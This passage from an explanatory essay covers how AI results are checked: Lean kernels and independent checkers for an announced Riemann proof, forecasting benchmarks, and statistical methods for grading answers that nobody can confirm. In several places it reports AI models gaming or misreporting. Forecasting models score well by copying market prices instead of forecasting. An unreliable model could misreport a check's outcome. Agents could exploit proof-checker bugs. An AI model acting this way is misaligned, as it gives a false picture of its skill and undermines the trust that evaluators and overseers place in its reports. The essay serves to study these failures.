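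Lawrence Paulson, a long-time developer of the rival proof assistant Isabelle, blamed Lean's design in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Machine Logic, 2026). Lean's kernel has to handle complicated definitions itself, while Isabelle builds them outside its kernel from a few basic principles. He also doubted the value of independent checkers. He knew of no case where one had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel missed, and compared such checkers to a spare car that breaks down along with the first.

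Paulson's point about design is persuasive, because the bug was in the kind of code he wants to keep out of kernels. His case against independent checkers weakened two days later, when de Moura reported that a search using an OpenAI system had found further mistakes in Lean's kernel and that nanoda caught all of them. But adding checkers helps less if they share code or ideas. Another checker, lean4lean, also had the Collatz bug, because its treatment of inductive types was adapted from the official kernel.

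### Kernels with proofs of their own

Using more checkers makes it less likely that the same false proof passes them all, but any checker can contain mistakes. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, wanted a checker with a mathematical proof that it never accepts a false theorem. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes how this idea led to con-leche, a checker that Claude wrote and proved correct under his supervision.

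The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts can be interpreted in ordinary set theory, so con-leche can't accept a contradiction unless set theory contains one. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) points out that the compiler that turns con-leche into a running program could still have bugs. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, a different programming language, and to prove that the translation, con-ron, follows the same method. A compiler bug that affects one program is unlikely to affect the other.

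This is somewhat circular, because Lean's official kernel checked the proof that con-leche is reliable, and a bug in that kernel could have let a faulty proof through. But a false theorem would pass both checkers only if con-leche also had a mistake that made it accept that theorem.

These precautions mattered for the Riemann proof because some of its code skips Lean's usual early checks, leaving only the kernel to catch errors. The Collatz disproof had also bypassed those checks. Lean's official kernel accepted all 175,187 files one by one, and nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche and con-ron also accepted the proof. Con-leche took three and a quarter minutes on 64 processor threads. According to Maier, two slow runs of the official kernel on the exported proof were still unfinished on 22 November.

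Three days later, Luke Sernau and others at Anthropic, working with Claude, released a rewritten proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that six kernels accepted the rewritten proof, including both official ones.

### Does trusting the proof mean trusting the AI?

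*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) argues that formal verification eases the problem of checking answers nobody can follow but doesn't eliminate it. People still have to understand how the tools behave and make sure the inputs are well specified. The paper instead proposes having AI critics search for errors. A stronger form of its objection is that anyone who believes the theorem is trusting Claude if Claude wrote 17 million lines that nobody can read.

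A proof checker's kernel applies the same rules whoever wrote the proof, so an invalid step fails even if the author is brilliant or dishonest. To accept a formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a reader has to trust the short formal statement, the Mathlib definitions it relies on, three standard axioms, and at least one of several checkers, some of which long predate the proof.

Marro and colleagues have a stronger case about the inputs and tools. AI wrote the definitions in Axiom's classification proof, so until somebody reads them, anyone who accepts the theorem is relying on an AI for what it means. AI also helped check the Riemann proof. Claude wrote con-leche, and Sutherland and Rubinstein both ran their checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. An unreliable model could misreport the result of a check without getting a false proof past any kernel.

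Having other people repeat the check is the best protection against that. Sutherland published the exported proof with a digital fingerprint, so others can confirm that they have the same file, and anyone whose computer has about 100 gigabytes of memory can run the checkers on it. Breitner also writes that he has not seen an AI agent try to exploit a Lean bug unless explicitly asked to. This is reassuring about current agents, but the purpose of using several kernels is to avoid relying on agents to behave well.

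### Knowing that it is true and knowing why

Mathematicians usually learn that a theorem is true by understanding why. But when the communities certified the Riemann proof, nobody, including Alpöge, could explain it from beginning to end.

A computer-checked proof is useful immediately, even to mathematicians who don't understand it. Thousands of published results assume the Riemann hypothesis, and mathematicians can now drop that assumption. Lean users have also combined the new theorem with an earlier formal proof to establish Robin's inequality, a statement about the divisors of whole numbers. But adapting the argument to a new problem usually requires understanding why it works. Alpöge's theorems don't cover the broader families of L-functions for which mathematicians expect a similar result.

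Readers have started to work out the proof's structure. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into three stages. The first sets an upper limit on certain weighted sums over the primes, across very long ranges of numbers. The second excludes zeros to the right of the critical line, because such a zero would affect those sums in a way the limit rules out. The third uses a symmetry of the zeta function to exclude zeros to the left, which leaves only the line itself.

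Nearly all the difficulty is in the first stage. Rubinstein's guide for human readers, a 265-page working draft, reduces that stage to thirteen hypotheses but does not yet prove any of them outright. The 76,000-line version is less than 1/200 as long as the original, so much of the original was probably unnecessary. But a short Lean proof can still be very hard to read.

A written explanation published alongside Lean code may not help either, because the two can contain different arguments. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen about OpenAI's September result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. They show that the Lean proof doesn't match the written one. The theorem in the Lean file can be correct while the written proof contains a mistake, so a reader who wants to learn from the written proof still has to check it.

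Mathematicians increasingly publish a computer-checked proof before an explanation of it. Lance Fortnow observes in Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) that they use Lean proofs as a time-stamp to claim a theorem they have not yet explained.

Sometimes the explanation follows quickly. The Exponential Time Hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the puzzle described earlier with true-or-false variables and three-variable rules. A puzzle with n variables has 2ⁿ combinations to try. Faster methods than trying them all existed, but the hypothesis was that every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps on the hardest puzzles, for some fixed c above zero. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated refutation with a Lean proof. Anthropic posted its own refutation, based on an algorithm that an internal Claude model had found on 16 October with no human input. Fortnow's *The Exponential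 Time Refutation* reports that researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

Simpler proofs make a result easier to understand and teach, but they are poor evidence that the original discovery was easy. The people who wrote them, like van den Essen with the Jacobian counterexample, already knew the answer.

### Fields without a kernel

Formal checking works better in some areas of mathematics than in others. Mathlib still lacks many definitions, and one attempt just to state the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, takes more than 10,000 lines beyond what Mathlib provides. Fortnow suspects that proofs in computational complexity grow especially long when formalised. Formal checking also cannot show whether a theorem is worth proving.

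Software is the closest case outside mathematics, and de Moura originally developed Lean at Microsoft to prove programs correct. Such a proof shows that a program meets its specification, but somebody has to write the specification. The Riemann hypothesis fits on one line, whereas a full specification of a hospital's record system could run to thousands of pages and still omit something important.

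In the natural sciences, a kernel can confirm that a prediction follows from a set of equations but not that the equations describe the world. Lean could check the arithmetic that derives a drug dose from a model of the body, but the dose would still be wrong if the model didn't fit the patient. A kernel is even less useful in law, history and business strategy, because these fields have no agreed axioms from which a correct judgement would follow.

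## Predictions checked against what happens

Politics, business and medicine have no proof checker, but an AI system can still make testable claims about them by predicting what will happen. Nobody needs to know the answer when the system makes its forecast, and after the event anyone can score the forecast, even someone who couldn't have made it or followed the reasoning behind it.

*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (Reddy and Karmakar, 2026) proposes training models on such outcomes because reality "cannot be gamed, only predicted". Forecasters cannot game the events themselves, but they can still get good scores by copying other people's forecasts or by being lucky.

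### Scoring a forecast

A forecast is usually a probability, so one outcome rarely proves it right or wrong. The standard measure is the Brier score. For each question, the evaluator takes the forecast p, subtracts the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't) and squares the result. The score is the average over all questions, and lower is better. Here are three invented forecasts:

| Event | Forecast | Outcome | (p − outcome)² |
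|---|---|---|---|
| The central bank cuts interest rates | 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 |
| The government falls by June | 0.6 | 0 | 0.36 |
| The company lists its shares | 0.2 | 0 | 0.04 |

The average is 0.41/3, or about 0.137. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25.

The Brier score, on which lower is better, rewards forecasters for reporting the probability they believe. Someone who believes that an event has probability q but announces p should expect a score of q(1 − q) + (p − q)², which is lowest when p equals q.

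Evaluators also check calibration. A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Three forecasts are far too few to show this. A forecaster can also be well calibrated without much skill. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* with 100 cardinals, one of whom will become pope. A forecaster who gives each cardinal a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated. Another gives 10% to each of five favourites and 0.5% to everyone else, and one of the favourites wins. The second forecaster looks badly calibrated, because 20% of the favourites won rather than 10%, but has the better (lower) Brier score, 0.0085 compared with 0.0099.

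Scores on different questions are hard to compare. Someone who knows only that an event happens 5% of the time can expect a score of 0.0475 by forecasting 5%, while the best possible expected score on a fair coin toss is 0.25. Forecasters therefore have to answer the same questions, or the evaluator has to adjust for difficulty.

### ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, asks AI systems 500 new yes-or-no questions every two weeks for its benchmark, ForecastBench. A program generates half of them from data series, for example whether the Philippines will have more riots than its recent average. The rest come from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and similar platforms. One such question is whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030.

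*ForecastBench* (2024) compared 17 models with a human baseline of 39 superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests, who answered one set of questions in July 2024. The superforecasters beat every model. By October 2025 their lead was small. In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger gave difficulty-adjusted Brier scores of 0.081 for the superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5.

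In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The top system, from Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and combines the forecasts of several models. A test of whether it was as accurate as the superforecasters gave a p-value of 0.41, so the data are quite compatible with equal accuracy, but also with a modest lead for either side.

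The new systems and the superforecasters have not answered the same questions. The institute links their scores statistically, through models that took part in between, and acknowledges that this link becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters in 2024 worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas they normally discuss questions in teams. Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the objection is sound. The baseline is the median of 39 forecasts, which is probably more accurate than a typical superforecaster and less accurate than a team that confers. The institute planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026.

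### Copying the market

On ForecastBench's market questions, forecasters can see a market price. The price is already a good forecast, so a model can get an excellent score by copying it or staying close to it, without forecasting anything. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's answers had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompt, and that it submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions.

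The remedy is to measure how much a forecaster improves on the market price. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous re-analysis, did this for 527 entries. Of these, 442 were significantly worse than the market, and none was significantly better after correcting for the number of tests. When ForecastBench's own test models didn't see the price, they were barely better than always answering 50%. When shown the price, they improved greatly but still did worse than if they had submitted it unchanged.

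The superforecasters and Cassi's system came closest to beating the market. On the 57 market questions from 2024 that have resolved, the superforecasters scored 0.083 and the market 0.100. Cassi's system beat the market by 0.022 on a different set. Each lead is statistically significant when considered on its own, which is fair because other people had singled out these two entries before the analysis. These leads are better evidence of forecasting skill than the entries' leaderboard positions, because copying the market price can't produce a lead over the market.

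### Tournaments with fresh human forecasts

The forecasting platform Metaculus avoids an outdated baseline by having ten of its professional forecasters, called Pros, compete each time. It hides their forecasts from the bots. In spring 2026 the Pros answered 99 questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver that quarter. Metaculus combined their forecasts and compared them with the combined forecasts of ten leading bots. In the table, zero means equal performance and a negative score means the Pros did better.

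| Season | Bot team's score against the Pros | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December, gives the latest results. Four of the ten Pros beat every individual bot, down from nine in the spring.

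People and bots compete on one leaderboard in the Metaculus Cup. De Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that a bot called laertes was leading the summer cup on 20 August, with the tournament still running, and that AI agents held five of the top ten places. De Neufville works with Preseen, an AI forecasting company whose system came third in the spring cup.

The blogger Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters "now equal or beat top human performance" on traditional questions. The live team contests support "equal", within a wide margin of error, but not yet "beat".

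### Why close contests need so many questions

Luck has a large effect on each question, so a small difference in skill shows only in a long average. With the margin formula from the first section, an evaluator who wants a margin of 2 needs

n = (2s/d)²

questions, where d is the gap in average score and s is the standard deviation of the question-by-question differences. Dominus gives a 95% interval for the superforecasters' lead over the market that implies an s of about 0.065.

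| Gap in Brier score | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | 42 |
| 0.01 | 170 |
| 0.005 | 680 |
| 0.001 | 17,000 |

Halving the gap quadruples the number of questions needed to confirm it. Cassi's lead over the market is about 0.005 larger than the superforecasters' lead. If Cassi and the superforecasters answered the same questions and their differences varied about as much, confirming that 0.005 gap would take nearly 700 questions. Even then, a real gap of that size would reach a margin of 2 only about half the time. The Metaculus contest is even closer. The differences in its spring round had a standard deviation of about 18 points. If the summer differences varied as much, confirming the Pros' summer lead of 0.26 would take nearly 20,000 questions.

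These numbers assume that the questions are independent. In practice, one election can affect the answers to dozens of questions about taxes, trade and student loans. If questions come in groups of k, and the score differences within a group have a correlation of r, then n questions give only as much information as

n / (1 + (k − 1)r)

independent ones. With r at 0.5, 100 questions in ten groups of ten are worth about 18. If all 100 depend on the same event, they are worth about two.

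Forecasters can also benefit from gambling when many questions depend on the same event. Suppose 100 questions will all resolve "yes" if one party wins an evenly balanced election, and "no" otherwise. An honest forecaster says 50% and scores 0.25, where lower is better. A gambler who says 95% is equally likely to score 0.0025 or 0.9025. That is much worse on average, but half the time the gambler beats every honest forecaster. Paleka and colleagues warn that the top entry among many is therefore likely to be overestimated, and they recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods.

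Stories about profits have the same problem. In Alexander (2026), *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a start-up founder says that his AI turned $35 into $2 million on the prediction market Kalshi in seven months, and Alexander believes him. But founders whose systems lost money have less reason to tell anyone, so an outsider can't judge how impressive the profit is without knowing how many people tried.

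### Backtests and leaked outcomes

Because waiting for events is slow, many researchers use backtests, in which a model predicts events that have already happened using only information available beforehand. The 2025 technical report *AIA Forecaster* found that its system performed indistinguishably from superforecasters on ForecastBench's questions from 2024. Metaculus's overview *AI forecasting in 2026* notes that papers claiming to beat top forecasters have relied on backtests. In Metaculus's own live contests, its Pro forecasters were still clearly ahead of AI systems in mid-2025.

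Backtests can leak the outcome. Paleka and colleagues imagine a researcher in 2025 who uses a question from 2021 asking whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the researcher could know the answer by 2025 only if it was "no". Search engines can also leak information about later events. A search for "Wuhan" limited to pages from before December 2018 prominently featured the city's virology institute, which became famous only with the pandemic.

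A model may also remember the outcome from its training. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) shows that even a partial memory improves the model's score a lot. Suppose forecasts are scored by their squared error, so lower is better, and without the memory the model would have given a 40% chance to an event that happened. Its score would have been 0.36. If the memory moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 70%, the score falls to 0.09, three-quarters of the way to a perfect score of 0.

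Researchers often look for leaks by checking whether a model does better on events from before its training cutoff, the date when its training data end. Zhang and Stadie made a similar comparison for five leading models, but used only questions that resolved after each model's cutoff, so the models couldn't have memorised the outcomes. Four of the five still did significantly better on the older questions. Training data legitimately include more information about the period just before the cutoff, which makes events soon after it easier to predict than later ones.

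Zhang and Stadie suggest looking for a sudden jump in error exactly at the cutoff, or comparing the model with another that can't have seen the outcomes. With these methods, they found one sign of leakage in leading models, but no significant leakage at the cutoffs of five other models that had done better on older questions. Better performance on older questions therefore doesn't always make a backtest worthless.

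### Predicting experiments

Experiments are well suited to testing forecasts because a laboratory produces the outcome under known conditions. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) describes BrainBench, an early test of this kind. The team took 200 abstracts from 2023 issues of the *Journal of Neuroscience* and changed the results in a copy of each. Participants had to pick the true version. For the models, the team calculated which version was less surprising, given the statistical patterns the model had learned.

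The models averaged 81.4% accuracy and 171 neuroscientists averaged 63.4%, where guessing would give 50%. Among people in the top fifth for self-rated expertise on an item, accuracy rose to 66.2%. The models did much worse when they saw only the altered sentences, which shows that they also used the background and methods.

BrainBench is a backtest, since the papers were already published, although the team found no sign that models had memorised them. In the test, models choose between two finished abstracts, one of which is true, and a scientist planning an experiment doesn't have that choice. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) showed that models trained on reversed text also do very well on BrainBench. A model can therefore predict these results better than neuroscientists without reading or reasoning as they do.

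Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 simulate the participants in 70 American survey experiments. Its predicted effects correlated with the real ones at 0.85, and it was at least as accurate as human forecasters. The correlation was 0.90 for unpublished studies, which GPT-4 can't have memorised.

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) compared how well a model and human experts could predict which of two ideas for improving AI systems had worked better in published tests. A version of GPT-4.1 that they had trained for this task was right about 29 of 45 pairs, while experts on language models were right about 22, about the same as guessing. The difference is only about 1.5 standard errors if the two sets of mistakes were independent, so the model's lead could be luck. The model also got 77% right on a much larger set that the experts didn't attempt.

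### Testing an AI's hypothesis in the laboratory

Researchers can also use a model to choose what to test. The company Insilico Medicine used AI to identify a protein, TNIK, as a target for treating idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs, and to design a drug that blocks it. Xu, Ren and colleagues reported a 71-patient trial of the drug, rentosertib, in *Nature Medicine* in 2025. After 12 weeks, the volume of air that patients could breathe out had, on average, risen by 98 millilitres in the highest-dose group and fallen by 20 millilitres in the placebo group.

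The trial compared the drug with a placebo, so it tests whether the AI's hypothesis was right. The early results are promising, but each group had fewer than 20 patients, so a larger trial needs to confirm them. The trial can't show that AI chooses targets better than people do, because it didn't test a human-chosen target for comparison.

A small experiment at Stanford made that comparison. Google's AI co-scientist, a group of cooperating agents, proposed three types of drug for liver scarring, and the geneticist Gary Peltz picked two others. His team tested all five on liver tissue grown in the laboratory. Two of the AI's three choices reduced scarring, and neither of Peltz's did. But if exactly two of the five work, someone picking three at random would include both 30% of the time. A convincing version would need dozens of hypotheses from each side, tested by people who don't know which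 side proposed each one.

### Delay and the road not taken

Even short-range forecasts take time to grade, so ForecastBench waits 50 days before it ranks a new system. A question about Mars in 2030 can stay open for years, and the model that answered it will be obsolete by the time it resolves. Live contests therefore mostly measure forecasts a few weeks or months ahead, and their results are little evidence of whether a system can foresee the effects of a new technology over 20 years.

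A good record on ordinary questions may not carry over to unusual ones either. According to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters in summer 2026 gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem that year. Alpöge and Claude's computer-checked proof of one of these problems, the Riemann hypothesis, came in November. One miss proves little, since events with a 5% chance should happen one time in 20, but Alexander reports that forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year.

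Claims about decisions are the hardest to check. A government deciding whether to raise a tax needs a forecast for each choice, but only the forecast for the choice it makes can be compared with what happens. Manheim's example of the drug that doctors refuse to prescribe illustrates this problem. A randomised trial can test a decision that recurs, such as which drug to give, but not a one-off decision to go to war.

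Asking what will happen if an event occurs doesn't solve the problem. Alexander gives the example of asking whether the economy will do badly if the Democrats win an election. The answer might be "yes" only because a bad economy helps the opposition win, not because a Democratic victory would harm the economy.

The Forecasting Research Institute is testing forecasts of cause and effect in Freeciv, a computer strategy game about building a civilisation. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and replay it repeatedly to see what happens under each alternative. Forecasting a game is easier than forecasting the world, but Alexander sees no obvious reason why the step from ordinary to causal forecasts should be harder in one than in the other. That is a reasonable starting assumption, but nobody can replay real history to confirm it.

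## Statistical evidence when nobody knows the right answers

Some answers can't be checked as clearly as a forecast whose outcome is known. A hospital may have no biopsy to confirm what a radiologist saw on an old scan, and a court can't find out what a defendant it kept in jail would have done on bail. Evaluators can still learn something by comparing answers with one another. If two radiologists disagree about whether a scan shows cancer, evaluators know that at least one is wrong, even if they can't tell which. They can use many such comparisons to put limits on accuracy, or even estimate it, but only with assumptions about the mistakes people and models make.

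### Limits from agreement

*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) describes how to show that a model is better than the average human annotator when the only available labels come from those annotators. Without the true labels, evaluators can observe only how often the annotators agree with one another and with the model.

Whenever two annotators are both right, they agree, so their agreement rate is at least the chance that both are right. Xu and colleagues assume that if one annotator is right about an item, another is at least as likely to be right about it as usual. This is plausible, since easy items tend to be easy for everyone. If aᵢ and aⱼ are the two annotators' true accuracies, then

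agreement(i, j) ≥ aᵢaⱼ

Averaging this over all pairs of K annotators, including each annotator paired with themselves (an agreement of 1), gives an upper limit U:

average human accuracy ≤ U = √((1/K²) Σᵢ Σⱼ agreement(i, j))

In other words, people who often disagree can't all be very accurate.

The evaluator combines the annotators' labels, usually by majority vote, and measures how often the model matches the combined label. This match rate, L, includes items that the model and the majority both got right and items where the model repeated the majority's mistake. The model's true accuracy includes the items both got right and the items only the model got right. So L is a lower limit on the model's accuracy if, where the majority is wrong, the model gives the true label at least as often as it repeats the majority's label. Xu and colleagues make a slightly stronger assumption, that on those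 items the model gives the true label more often than any particular wrong one.

If L is greater than U, the model must be more accurate than the average annotator. The evaluator also has to allow for luck in the choice of items. With N independently sampled items, the confidence in this conclusion is at least

1 − exp(−2Nt²) − exp(−2Ns²)

where t and s are safety margins for the two measured rates, chosen so that L − s = √(U² + t).

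### A true certificate and a false one

Suppose five doctors label scans as cancerous or healthy. Each doctor is right 90% of the time, a program is right 98% of the time, and all their mistakes are independent. Any two doctors agree on 82% of scans, so U is 92.5%. The program matches the doctors' majority on 97.2% of scans, which is enough to correctly certify it as more accurate than the average doctor. The evaluator would need about 2,000 scans to do so with 95% confidence.

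Now suppose that 10% of scans show a kind of tumour that four of the doctors always miss and the fifth always sees. All five are right about every other scan. The program has learned from the majority's labels and reproduces them perfectly, so it misses these tumours too.

| | Independent mistakes | Shared mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Average agreement between two doctors | 82% | 96% |
| Upper limit on the doctors' average accuracy (U) | 92.5% | 98.4% |
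| Program's match with the majority (L) | 97.2% | 100% |
| Certified as better than the average doctor? | Yes | Yes |
| Doctors' true average accuracy | 90% | 92% |
| Program's true accuracy | 98% | 90% |

The second certificate is false. The upper limit still holds, but the lower limit doesn't, because the program repeats the majority's mistake every time. More data would only increase the formula's confidence in the wrong conclusion, to about 98% with 20,000 scans.

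This is a serious problem for any model trained on human labels, because training rewards it for reproducing the labels, including the mistakes. Xu and colleagues checked their assumptions on computer-generated pictures with known answers, where the task was to name the most common colour or shape. When the combined label of ten annotators was wrong about the shape, a weaker model was right 58% of the time and a stronger one 89%, so the assumption held. But these models seem to have learned from the generated pictures themselves, so they would have had no human mistakes to copy. Each task also had only 100 test pictures.

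Xu and colleagues then applied the method to published language models from 2015 to 2020. On SNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, a model called SemBERT matched the combined human label on 91.9% of 10,000 items. This was above U, which was 90.4%, so the model passed, with a reported confidence of 99.99%.

That confidence comes from a looser calculation, which leaves out each annotator's agreement with themselves and lowers the limit to 87.9%. The looser limit is only an approximation and can be too low. If one annotator is always right and another is right half the time on yes-or-no questions, their average accuracy is 75%, but they agree on 50% of the questions, so the looser formula gives a limit of 71%. With the strict limit, the confidence for SemBERT would be about 70%. No model came close to passing on a five-category test of sentiment in film reviews, where the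 best match rate was 59% and even the looser limit was 66%.

### Asking specialists what the answer is not

A patient's symptoms may span so many specialities that no single doctor can make the diagnosis, but a cardiologist may still be sure that the heart isn't the cause. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to estimate a model's accuracy from such eliminations.

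Each question has K possible answers, and each answer falls in a different specialist's field. The evaluator picks one specialist at random and asks only whether the answer from their field is right. If the specialist says yes, the evaluator knows the right answer. If the specialist says no, the evaluator can rule out that answer, which is equally likely to be any of the K − 1 wrong ones because the evaluator picked the specialist at random.

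A model that has the right answer never picks the option that was ruled out. A model with a wrong answer picks it with probability 1/(K − 1). So if q is the share of these questions on which the model avoids the ruled-out option, its accuracy is

A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2)

Suppose specialists rule out one of four options on each of 600 questions, and the model picks the ruled-out option on 30 of them. Then q is 0.95 and the estimated accuracy is 3 × 0.95 − 2, or 85%. The 95% margin of error is about five points; it would be about three if the evaluator knew all 600 answers.

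An evaluator needs n × (1 + (K − 2)/A) eliminations to match the precision of n known answers. That is about 3.4 eliminations per known answer in this example, but 71 for a model that is right 20% of the time on questions with 16 options.

Yin and colleagues tested the formula on exams with known answers by generating the eliminations from the answer keys. They used two small OpenAI models, GPT-4.1-nano for the mathematics questions and GPT-5-nano for the rest. The estimates below are averages of three runs, each with 300 eliminations (120 for GPQA). Those in the last column use more eliminations and also include known answers for some questions.

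| Exam | Score on the full key | Estimate from eliminations | Estimate from both |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 78.0% | 77.0% | 78.0% |
| MedQA (medical licensing) | 92.7% | 92.7% | 91.9% |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 59.5% | 59.2% | 65.1% |
| MATH (multiple choice) | 44.2% | 48.4% | 44.9% |

The averages were mostly close, but single runs varied a lot. On MMLU-Pro, the three estimates from eliminations had a standard deviation of 12.5 points. The method did worst on a small Japanese test of matching financial reports to 16 industries, where eliminations gave 10.8%, compared with 19.4% from known answers. Yin and colleagues also used eliminations as feedback for programs that design AI agents, and the resulting agents beat hand-designed ones.

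No doctor or financial analyst took part in these experiments, so the simulated specialists never made a mistake. Real specialists might, and here too, a mistake they share with the model would raise the model's score. For example, if a cardiologist wrongly rules out an unusual heart disease that the model also missed, the model gets credit for avoiding an option that was correct.

The method also doesn't help an evaluator test a model on questions that are too hard for the whole panel. If the evaluator asked all K specialists about a question, and each knew their own field, one of them would say yes and the answer would be known. Eliminations therefore only make it easier to test a model on questions that are too broad for any one expert. A claim of superhuman accuracy would also need a human score for comparison, which the formula doesn't provide.

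### Contradictions in superhuman chess

Some questions are too hard for any panel, but people may still know how their answers must be related. For example, nobody can say for certain who is winning in a complicated chess position, but if White and Black swap places, their chances must swap too. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) tested Leela Chess Zero, a program far stronger than any human, for violations of such rules. Leela rates a position from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win), and each rule below compares two positions that should have the same rating.

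| Change to the position | Positions tested | Ratings differ by more than 0.05 | By more than 0.25 | By more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate or reflect a board without pawns | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Play Leela's recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Play the only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Swap White and Black | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | Under 0.01% |

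Large contradictions were rare, but some were extreme. In a position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, it put Black's chance at 0%, because the move let White force checkmate. Small differences in the second row are weaker evidence, since a rating can legitimately become a little more certain as the game progresses.

Giving Leela eight times as much search reduced the number of failures by a factor of three to seven. A program that searched for contradictions found up to nine times as many severe ones as random sampling did. Stockfish, another superhuman chess program, also occasionally broke each of the rules. It may do so less often with more search time. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) describes a replication of a similar test in which Stockfish was much more consistent when it searched deeper and the positions came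 from real games.

The claim that Leela plays better than people rests on the games it has won, so these findings don't cast doubt on it. But they show that some of its individual judgements are badly wrong, which a beginner can confirm by comparing two boards. A beginner can also confirm KataGo's misjudgement of a ring of stones, although the evaluators had to train an opponent to find that flaw.

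### Forecasts that contradict each other

Fluri and colleagues also tested language models' forecasts of events years in the future. The probabilities that an event will and won't happen must add up to 100%. Rewording a question shouldn't change the forecast, and the predicted world record for the 100 metres can't get slower over time. Forecasts for two events A and B must obey Bayes' rule, P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A).

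| Rule | Strong violations, GPT-3.5-turbo | Strong violations, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording doesn't change the forecast | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Quantities change only in the possible direction | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

GPT-4 improved greatly on every rule except the last. Fluri and colleagues take this as a sign that more complex rules may keep exposing errors as models improve. But the rates aren't comparable between rows. For an event and its opposite, a strong violation means the two probabilities add up to a total more than 20 percentage points away from 100%. For Bayes' rule, the team took the square root of the difference between the two sides, so a gap of just over four points counts as a strong violation.

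The team also asked GPT-3.5-turbo whether to grant bail to 1,560 real suspects, and then asked again with the criminal records changed. In 78 cases the model denied bail based on the suspect's real record but granted it based on a worse one. Few legal experts would defend that pattern, even though they may disagree about who should get bail.

The follow-up *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) covered ten rules of probability and measured each violation by the profit a gambler could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. It counted violations at least as bad as giving an event a 50% chance and its opposite 60%. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models of the time, committed violations that large on more than half of the pairs of opposites.

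Paleka and colleagues then used events that had since resolved to check whether consistent forecasters were also accurate. The results depended on the consistency rule. Violations of the most informative rule, that P(A) × P(B given A) must equal P(A and B), had a correlation of 0.92 with forecasting error on one set of questions and 0.71 on another. For the rule about opposites, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36, so on the second set the forecasters who were less consistent by that rule tended to be more accurate.

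The rule about opposites is less informative because a forecaster who knows nothing and answers 50% to every question never breaks it. The same forecaster breaks the other rule, since 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5. Even so, consistency may partly reflect general ability, because better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate.

### Tests of current models

Two studies from autumn 2026 applied consistency checks to recent models. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) asked 15 models, including Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, about the next-day price movements of unnamed stocks. Each question went to a separate session, so a model couldn't see its earlier answers.

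One model gave a 40.00% chance of a small fall and a 38.33% chance of a small rise, which add up to 78.33%, but it gave an 81.67% chance of one or the other. A gambler trading at the model's probabilities can buy bets on the small fall and the small rise, sell a bet on "one or the other", and keep the difference whatever the stock does. If each bet pays out a third of a dollar, the guaranteed profit is (0.8167 − 0.7833)/3, or about 1.1 cents.

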